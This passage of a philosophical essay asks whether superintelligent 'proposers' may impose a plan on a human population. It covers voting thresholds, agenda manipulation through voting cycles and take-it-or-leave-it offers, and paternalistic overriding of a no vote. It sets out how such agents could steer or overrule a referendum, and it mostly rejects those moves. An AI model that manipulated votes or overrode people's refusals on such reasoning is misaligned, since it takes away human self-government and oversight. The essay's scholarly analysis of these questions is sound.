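The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff gave the classic argument for unanimity in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He held that people have a duty to decide for themselves what they ought to do, so they cannot simply obey someone else's commands. If everyone votes on every law, and a law passes only when nobody objects, each person obeys only what she has chosen. Under majority rule, those who lose the vote have to follow other people's decisions. To meet Wolff's standard, the proposers would need a unanimous vote for the plan and another for each rule they made afterward.

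Unanimity is nearly impossible in a large population, so a unanimous result would be better evidence of intimidation than of agreement. If each of the 8 million adults had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, and they decided independently, the chance of everyone accepting would be about 1 in 3,000.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared the costs of different voting rules. A person bears *external costs* when others make decisions that harm her. Requiring more people to agree lowers these costs, which reach zero under unanimity because she can veto anything harmful. But it raises *decision costs*, such as the time spent bargaining. Under unanimity, the last few people to agree can demand special favors. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that people should choose the rule with the lowest total cost, and that this rule would vary with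 the kind of decision. They thought people might unanimously accept a constitution that let smaller majorities decide ordinary matters.

By their reasoning, control over births calls for a larger majority than control over energy, because the losers have more to fear from it. But a high threshold is dangerous in the worked case, because each year of further bargaining would add a risk of about 1.8%, or roughly 180,000 expected deaths. Critics of Buchanan and Tullock object that a veto protects people only from action, and that doing nothing can be just as harmful. If one man's refusal blocked the plan, the other 7,999,999 adults would bear the consequences.

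Simple majority rule favors neither acceptance nor refusal. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that always gives an answer, treats all voters and both options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. Requiring two-thirds gives each opponent of a plan more power than each supporter. Goodin nevertheless thinks that larger majorities can be more democratic for big decisions such as changing a constitution. The case for that seems strong here, because a population that refuses the plan now can accept it next year, but it can never undo acceptance. A sensible ballot might let a simple majority approve 20 years of energy limits and require three-quarters for anything permanent.

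### Those who vote no

Under any threshold short of unanimity, a plan can pass without the consent of the people who voted against it. In the count above, 2.4 million adults voted no and another 2 million did not vote. Locke argued that a community must act as one body, and that a body has to move where the greater force carries it. This gives people who have already agreed to act together a good reason to follow the majority, but it does not show that the 2.4 million opponents ever agreed to let the majority hand them over to new rulers.

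Peter Singer argued in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973) that someone who freely takes part in a fair vote leads others to believe she will accept the result, and that this creates an obligation much like one created by consent. But an opponent may vote only because staying at home would help the plan pass. If she announces in advance that she will not accept a yes vote, nobody can reasonably rely on her to obey. Singer's argument also does not cover the 2 million who did not vote.

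Opponents might be able to leave, if there is somewhere outside the proposers' reach. Otherwise the population could let them accept only part of the plan. Denmark got a similar arrangement after 50.7% of its voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, in June 1992. Other governments agreed that Denmark could stay out of the common currency and certain other policies, and 56.7% voted yes in May 1993. Opponents of the plan might similarly accept the energy limits but decline the limits on births. The Danish case also shows a risk that a stronger party will keep asking until it gets the answer it wants, so the population would need a rule on how soon the proposers could ask again after losing.

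How many people can opt out depends on how the protection works. If the limits on births are effective as long as 90% of adults follow them, 800,000 adults can be exempt. That is a third of the 2.4 million opponents, so the rest would still have to comply. A lottery would be a fair way to choose among people with similar objections, though someone whose religion forbids her to comply might reasonably be exempted first. People who opt out would benefit from everyone else's sacrifice, so the population could ask them for something in return, such as extra work on its defenses.

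The hardest case is a plan that works only if everyone joins. Each opponent can then expose the other ten million people to a 30% risk by refusing. Forcing her to comply may be permissible for the same reason that officials may quarantine a man with a deadly infection. They don't claim that he has consented. They have to release him once he is no longer dangerous, and they should make his confinement as bearable as they can. If this reasoning justifies ruling the 2.4 million opponents, it justifies only the restrictions that protect others, and only while the danger lasts.

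If the plan needs everybody to take part, nobody can be exempted. The proposers have an incentive to claim this, because without exemptions there would be no independent community to compare with their rule. The population should therefore ask for evidence that the plan needs everybody, such as a trial in which a few districts stay out.

### Who writes the options?

Even a fair count can give an unfair result if one side chooses what people vote on. Suppose the 6 million voters form three blocs of 2 million and have three options: the full plan, a limited plan that covers only energy for 20 years and gives less protection, and refusal.

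| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who most want safety | Full plan | Limited plan | Refusal |
| Those who most fear permanent rule | Limited plan | Refusal | Full plan |
| Those who dislike half measures | Refusal | Full plan | Limited plan |

Four million voters prefer the full plan to the limited one, four million prefer the limited plan to refusal, and four million prefer refusal to the full plan. Each option therefore loses to one of the others. Suppose officials hold a vote between two of the options, then a second vote between the winner and the third. If people vote for what they prefer each time, the third option always wins. To get the full plan, the proposers only need to arrange for the first vote to be between the limited plan and refusal.

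Voters who foresee this can vote strategically. If those who most fear permanent rule supported refusal in the first round, refusal would beat the full plan in the second. But proposers who expected this could put the full plan against refusal first and leave the limited plan until last. The bloc that dislikes half measures would then vote for the full plan in the first round, because refusal would lose to the limited plan in the final one. The full plan would win, although two-thirds of voters prefer refusal to it.

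The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that such cycles can extend to almost every possible option. The original result is in McKelvey (1976), *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, and McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved a more general version. It requires the following conditions:

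1. The options differ in at least two ways, such as how strict the energy limits are and how long they last.
2. People choose between two options at a time by majority vote.
3. Each person's preferences are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in an option makes only a tiny difference to how much she likes it, and no two people's preferences coincide locally.
4. No option can survive a vote against every other one. With two or more dimensions, this is nearly always true.

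Suppose three equal regions share 99 units of electricity, each region votes for whatever gives it more, and the proposers keep what the regions do not get. Under these conditions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that are worse for every region than the starting point.

| Proposal | North | Center | South | Proposers | Who votes for it |
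|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First vote | 40 | 40 | 0 | 19 | North and Center |
| Second vote | 41 | 0 | 1 | 57 | North and South |
| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 | Center and South |

Every proposal wins by two regions to one, but after three votes all the regions have far less than they started with.

Controlling a real vote this way is much harder. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the person setting the agenda has to know everyone's preferences, and that voters must not vote strategically and must be willing to switch for tiny gains. The agenda may also have to be impractically long. They relate its length to the size of a circle they call the "yolk." They imagine each voter's ideal policy as a point on a map, and draw every line that has no more than half of the points on either side.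 The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all these lines. The smaller it is, the more rounds of voting it takes to move the result away from the center of opinion.

Superintelligent proposers could overcome some of these obstacles. They might predict people's preferences better than any human politician, and they could easily work out a sequence of 200 votes. But they could not make the population vote 200 times, and voters would probably become suspicious within the first few rounds.

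A simple safeguard is to hold a final vote between the surviving proposal and refusal. Feld and colleagues note that parliaments in the Anglo-American tradition normally hold the vote on the status quo last. An option that would lose to refusal then cannot win, so in the three-bloc example the proposers could not get the full plan, whatever order they chose for the earlier votes.

This safeguard is weaker when refusal is terrible. The proposers in the worked case do not need a cycle, because they make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In 1978, the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed that someone who can make such an offer can get voters to accept more when the alternative is worse. Suppose voters differ only over how long the proposers should rule. The middle voter, with half of the others preferring a shorter rule and half a longer one, wants 20 years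 but thinks refusing would be as bad as 300 years of the proposers' rule. If the proposers ask for 299 years, she will vote yes, and so will a majority.

The population needs to be able to put its own proposals on the ballot. A citizens' assembly could draft a 20-year plan, or one without control over births. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* reports that computer scientists are developing systems that learn people's preferences and write proposals that a large majority would support. Such a system could help the assembly if the proposers had no part in running it. But an alternative is worth voting for only if someone will carry it out. If nobody else can remove the danger, the proposers can veto every option they did not write by declining to take part.

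## May a refusal be overridden for the population's own good?

Suppose instead that 3.6 million of the 6 million people who vote reject the plan and 2.4 million accept it. The proposers think the population has made a terrible mistake and consider imposing the plan anyway.

Agents who override a refusal for the population's own good are acting paternalistically. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for paternalism: someone interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will promote her good. Agents who took control of births would meet the first condition, but agents who deflected an asteroid after a no vote hardly would, since everyone would be as free as before.

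### The unsafe bridge

In *Applications*, the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

*Soft* paternalists would stop a choice only if it is uninformed or involuntary, or only until they find out whether it is. Joel Feinberg defended this view in *Harm to Self* (1986). In Gerald Dworkin's version of the bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. If he turns out to know the danger and want to die, a soft paternalist has to let him cross. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

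However, Mill added that if the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think, others should warn him and then leave him alone. A 30% chance of catastrophe over 20 years is also a danger rather than a certainty, so by Mill's rule the proposers should explain the risk as well as they can and then respect the answer.

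Feinberg held that the riskier a choice is, and the harder it is to reverse, the more voluntary it has to be before others must respect it. Refusing the plan is very risky, so the population should refuse only after careful thought. But accepting it is irreversible, so a standard strict enough to disqualify the refusal would probably disqualify an acceptance too.

A no vote could still rest on a plain mistake. Suppose 900,000 of the opponents misread a leaflet and thought the danger without the plan was 3%. If they had all voted yes, the plan would have won by 3.3 million to 2.7 million. Soft paternalism would justify correcting the mistake and holding another vote, but not counting those 900,000 votes as yes, because some of these people might have refused anyway.

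### Does every refusal look uninformed?

The proposers might argue that soft paternalism already allows them to overrule any human decision:

1. Others may stop a choice that a person makes in ignorance of important facts.
2. Anyone who refuses the plan is ignorant of important facts that the proposers know.
3. So the proposers may stop anyone from refusing.

If this argument works, the difference between soft and hard paternalism disappears whenever one side is much cleverer than the other. But a person can know enough to decide without knowing as much as someone else. Although a cardiologist knows far more than her patient about what smoking does to arteries, a patient who understands that cigarettes may kill him and smokes anyway is still making an informed choice.

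Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, argues that interference can be justified when a person falls below some threshold of competence and the interference would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. He warns that what he calls a "competence gap" is not enough on its own, because nobody may take over the decisions of a quite competent adult just because he would make them even better. The arrival of superintelligent agents widens the gap enormously but does not push anyone below the threshold.

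If human ignorance disqualifies a refusal, it also disqualifies an acceptance, so the proposers had no reason to hold a vote. They could fairly reply that paternalists need to stop only harmful choices, and can leave alone people who choose well by luck. But the proposers would then be deciding which choices are harmful, and the vote would count only when it agreed with them.

The case is harder if no human could grasp the missing fact. The man at the bridge can learn a few words of English, but no one could ever learn enough to follow this explanation, so a temporary hold would become permanent. People can still understand that there is an explanation they cannot follow, and they can find out how often the proposers have been right about such things before. Someone who refuses after hearing this is knowingly taking a gamble, much like a patient who turns down an operation she could never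 have performed herself.

The reasons for a refusal matter too. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes choices that are mistaken by the person's own standards from those that are mistaken only by somebody else's. A father who cares most about his children's survival, and votes no because he wrongly thinks the plan is useless, has made a mistake by his own standards, but a woman who understands the figures and would rather live freely with a 30% risk has not. However, Ben-Moshe counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as part of her own standards, so the proposers could claim that the woman's ideal self would have voted yes. The population would then face all the difficulties of checking an extrapolated volition, and the added problem that the claim contradicts her actual vote.

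### Welfare and autonomy

Philosophers who object to paternalism disagree about why it is wrong, and some of their reasons no longer apply when the paternalist is superintelligent.

One objection to paternalism is that it usually leaves people worse off, because they know their own lives better than officials do. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) describes this as a practical argument that a policy of permitting interference does more harm than good in the long run. The objection would largely not apply to proposers who could predict how each person's life would go.

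On a crude calculation, the proposers might make people much better off by overriding their refusal. Suppose everyone would live another 50 years without a catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would strike immediately. People would then live 35 more years on average if the refusal stood, and 48.5 under the plan. The plan would leave them worse off only if the proposers' rule made each year of life less than about 72% as good. Assuming an immediate catastrophe exaggerates the benefit, since people would enjoy some of those years before it came, but the benefit is still large.

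But running one's own life may be part of what makes it go well. Mill thought a person's own way of living was best for him partly because it was his own. If that is right, even a perfect forecast of people's health and mood would leave out something they lose when others overrule them, though that loss need not be 28%.

The autonomy objection holds that adults have a right to make certain decisions for themselves, including bad ones, so it does not depend on weighing benefits and harms. Followers of Kant often add that overruling a competent adult for her own sake treats her as a mere means to her own welfare. The proposers' superior intelligence does not answer this objection, which applies even if they would choose well. They could reply that, by preventing deaths, the plan protects more autonomy than it takes away. But that assumes the right to decide should be maximized across a lifetime,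 which many of its defenders deny.

### Is it an insult if it is true?

A third objection is that paternalism is insulting. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox 2019) gives an example in which nobody loses any liberty. Angus is trying to quit smoking, and his brother Malcolm expects him to fail. Every morning, Malcolm goes round the local shops and buys up all the cigarettes of Angus's favorite brand. Even if Malcolm is right about his brother's willpower, he insults Angus by treating him like a child.

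Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong both base their accounts of paternalism on this kind of disrespect. For Shiffrin, a paternalist substitutes her own judgment or agency for another person's, on matters that are properly that person's to control, because she regards her own as better in some respect. For Quong, a paternalist tries to benefit someone because she thinks he would fail to look after his own interests even if he had the relevant information.

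This difference matters when the proposers' judgment really is superior. They could think highly of human judgment and still think their own much better, as a chess grandmaster can admire an opponent he always beats. Overriding a refusal would then be paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, but might not be on Quong's. Quong's definition also would not apply if the proposers thought people only lacked information, but then the obvious remedy would be to inform them.

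On Shiffrin's account, a paternalist can insult a person even when he is right that he judges better, because he may fail to respect her *authority* over her own affairs. A surgeon who sedates a patient after she refuses an operation treats her body as his to decide about, even if his judgment is better than hers. This answers the proposers if they say that a true belief insults nobody. They might also point out that a parent does not insult a toddler by holding her hand near a road, but the toddler cannot yet run her own life, whereas the adults in the population can.

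*A Third Theory of Paternalism* (Cornell 2015) argues that a paternalistic action is wrong because it expresses the view that the other person can't make good judgments for herself. Superior agents could avoid some of this by choosing their words and methods carefully, but it would be hard to cancel a referendum without implying that the voters can't judge well for themselves.

Fox doubts that paternalism carries any special insult. He thinks it is one way among many of failing to respect people as agents, and that genuine care makes it less bad. A well-meaning paternalist who gets it wrong is therefore less to blame than someone who ignores people's wishes for other reasons. The proposers could claim this partial excuse in version 1 if they acted out of concern for the people they overruled. They could hardly claim to be acting out of care in version 4, because there they could easily remove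 the danger and won't.

### Mill on peoples unready for liberty

In *On Liberty*, Mill excluded children from his defense of freedom, along with whole peoples that he thought could not yet improve through free and equal discussion. He called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians," provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it.

From 1823 Mill worked for one such government, the East India Company, which ruled much of India. *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos* recounts that he spent most of the next 35 years drafting official documents on Indian policy. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, Mill held that barbarians had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would fit them to become one as soon as possible. Mark Tunick defends him as a "tolerant imperialist" who wanted to protect legal rights and conflicting opinions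 in India, and did not want to force Indians into a Western mold. Even on this reading, Indians had no say in whether the British should rule them.

British rule in India did badly by Mill's own test. It lasted until 1947, nearly two centuries after it began in Bengal, yet the 1951 census found that only about 18% of Indians could read and write. Throughout that time, the people who decided whether Indians were ready for self-government stood to lose power if they said yes.

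This history is good evidence about what happens when rulers judge their own subjects' readiness. It is much weaker evidence about superior minds, because the British had only better weapons and a theory that flattered them, not superior minds. A defender of the proposers can fairly say that the proposers' superiority is real and that the population could test it.

But Mill's exception covers only people who cannot yet improve through discussion, however clever their ruler is. A population that has just spent 90 days arguing about energy policy plainly can. Mill also wanted despotism to prepare people for freedom, and the plan would never end. A promise to return power once humans caught up with the proposers would be worthless if they never could.

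### When a majority refuses for everyone

Treating the population as one person, as this section has done so far, leaves out the people who wanted rescue. A man who walks onto a dangerous bridge risks his own life, but a majority that votes against rescue also risks the lives of those who voted for it, those who did not vote, and children.

The plan's 27-point cut in risk amounts to 2.7 million expected lives, which divide up like this:

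| Group | Number of people | Expected lives saved by the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who voted no | 3.6 million | 972,000 |
| Adults who voted yes | 2.4 million | 648,000 |
| Adults who did not vote | 2 million | 540,000 |
| Children | 2 million | 540,000 |

Nearly two-thirds of the benefit would go to people who never refused it. To that extent, the proposers would be protecting people from others' choices, which is much easier to justify than paternalism. Medical law already allows this. An adult may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, but doctors may give one to her child even if she objects.

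*Political Paternalism* quotes an example that extends Mill's bridge to a crowd. A hundred marathon runners are about to cross a bridge that can hold only ten, and nobody can warn them. Fencing off the bridge seems right, even though no single runner would cause it to collapse. But the fence gives all the runners what they want, while many of the plan's opponents have heard the warning and want something else.

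As with quarantine, protecting others justifies only the restrictions needed to protect them, and only while the danger lasts. If the proposers could shield the 2.4 million supporters and the children separately, they should do that and leave the opponents alone. They would not need to overrule the vote in version 2, where they could withdraw their threat, or in version 4, where they could remove the danger without ruling anyone. In version 1, protecting the supporters and children may conflict with respecting the vote, because the catastrophe kills everyone or no one and only the plan can prevent it. That could justify limited emergency measures against the majority's will, but not a permanent say over births.

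### Is democracy owed to people who would vote it away?

The complaint that overruling a vote is paternalistic is also weaker because a vote affects other people. Estlund argues that a voter exercises a share of power over her neighbors as well as governing herself. Her claim to keep that share is therefore weaker than her claim to decide about her own life.

He suggests that a different right might protect democracy, a right against *asymmetrical subjection*. Subjection is symmetrical when no one has a legal power over another person that the other person lacks over them. Even a paternalistic law can be symmetrical, since the voters who require seat belts have to wear them too. So the exceptions people accept to the rule against paternalism do not show that this right has similar exceptions.

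If the proposers ruled, they would have more power over the laws than anyone else and would be exempt from limits on births. Estlund gives the example of officials from a colonizing state who hold extra power in a colony, which was roughly Mill's position.

Estlund does not treat this right as absolute. He thinks it implausible that people must keep democracy however disastrous the results, and asks how much better an alternative would have to be. If refusal meant certain death for everyone and a one-week curfew were the only remedy, few people would insist on the vote. The plan offers a smaller benefit than that curfew and takes far more from people. And if the right can be overridden only when people's competence falls below some threshold, then besides pointing to 2.7 million expected lives, the proposers would have to show that the voters were incompetent by a standard that does not rise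 with the proposers' own intelligence. A defender of the plan could answer that the threshold should matter less with this many lives at stake. Estlund leaves the exact balance open.

Estlund begins with an old puzzle about whether democracy is required even if voters would decide against it. He does not try to solve it, but his argument suggests part of an answer. If the right to democracy belonged to the people as a single agent, that agent might be able to give it up. Estlund is skeptical that there is such an agent and considers the rights of individuals instead. Suppose 5 million adults vote to end democracy and 3 million vote to keep it. The majority is then giving away the minority's protection along with its own, so keeping democracy despite the vote would protect the minority.

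If all 8 million voted to end the course, no dissenting adults would be left to protect. Anyone who still insisted that they keep it would have to appeal to children and later generations, or else admit to overruling the adults for their own good. Mill's refusal to enforce slave contracts is paternalistic in much the same way. Gerald Dworkin treats that refusal as limiting people's freedom now so that they have more later.

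### "They will thank us later"

In an earlier essay also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will come to see the wisdom of the restrictions. The proposers could make the same wager by imposing the plan now and expecting the population to approve of it in 30 years.

*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) severely tests this idea. In the story, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their children, who are conscious and die in agony, and regard this as virtuous. The Superhappies are far more advanced, have abolished suffering among themselves, and feel the pain of others as their own. They propose to alter humans to remove bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.

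In return for the changes they demand of the other two species, the Superhappies offer to change themselves by acquiring a sense of humor and learning to make art that humans enjoy. To compensate the Babyeaters, who will have to stop eating conscious children, humans and Superhappies will both start producing extra infants and eating most of them before they become conscious. When Akon, the ship's commander, objects that humans have chosen to live with pain, the Superhappies' leader answers that her species gives that choice less weight than his does. She adds that human children have no philosophy of pain and only want it to stop.

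In one ending, humanity gives in. A quarter of the ship's crew have killed themselves by then, and many parents have died along with their children. Akon expects that once the survivors have become more like the Superhappies, they will regret those deaths more bitterly and will also regret not having eaten the infants' bodies. He then boards an alien ship and lives happily from then on.

When an intervention changes the values by which people judge it, they are likely to approve of it whether or not it was good for them, so their later approval does not justify it. The altered humans would approve of this intervention, but they would also approve of eating infants, which few readers will count in its favor. People would also thank aliens who made them love pain.

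Gratitude can be evidence that an imposed choice was good if it would have been less likely had the choice been bad. Suppose a mother makes her daughter practice the piano. If the daughter would thank her 80% of the time when the lessons were good for her, and 20% of the time when they weren't, her thanks should raise an observer's confidence in the lessons from 50% to 80%. If the proposers of a course could make 99% of people grateful whether or not it was good for them, an observer who started at 50% should stay there.

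Control over births and migration would let the proposers influence who is there to be asked, even though the plan does not involve rewiring anybody's brain. A survey taken a century later would leave out everyone the proposers had kept from being born or from entering the country, as well as people who had died in despair, like the crew members in the story.

As with Fred and his diamond, being grateful afterward doesn't mean that people consented beforehand. The law does allow something close to consent after the fact. If an agent buys a house for a client without her permission, she can adopt the purchase later, and it then binds her much as if she had authorized it. But she has to know the important facts and be free to reject the deal. People who had lived for 30 years under rulers they could not remove would not have that freedom. If people could reject the arrangement and chose to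 keep it, their choice could make it legitimate from then on, but only for them.

In Yudkowsky's other ending, humanity's refusal stands, but the people who protect it override the choices of others. The ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and is not allowed to take command, stuns Akon and takes over. The crew then destroys a star to block the aliens' route to the rest of humanity. About fifteen billion people live in that system, and there is time to evacuate fewer than a tenth of its children. Nobody asks the residents whether they would rather die than live without pain.

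The proposers could learn more by leaving the no vote in place and offering a trial to the 2.4 million people who voted yes. Volunteers could live under the proposers' rule in one region for two years, with no changes to their minds and the right to leave at any time. The trial would not protect them from an all-or-nothing danger, but it would show what life under the proposers was like. The volunteers would start out friendlier to the plan than other people, so the most useful opinions would come from those who left.
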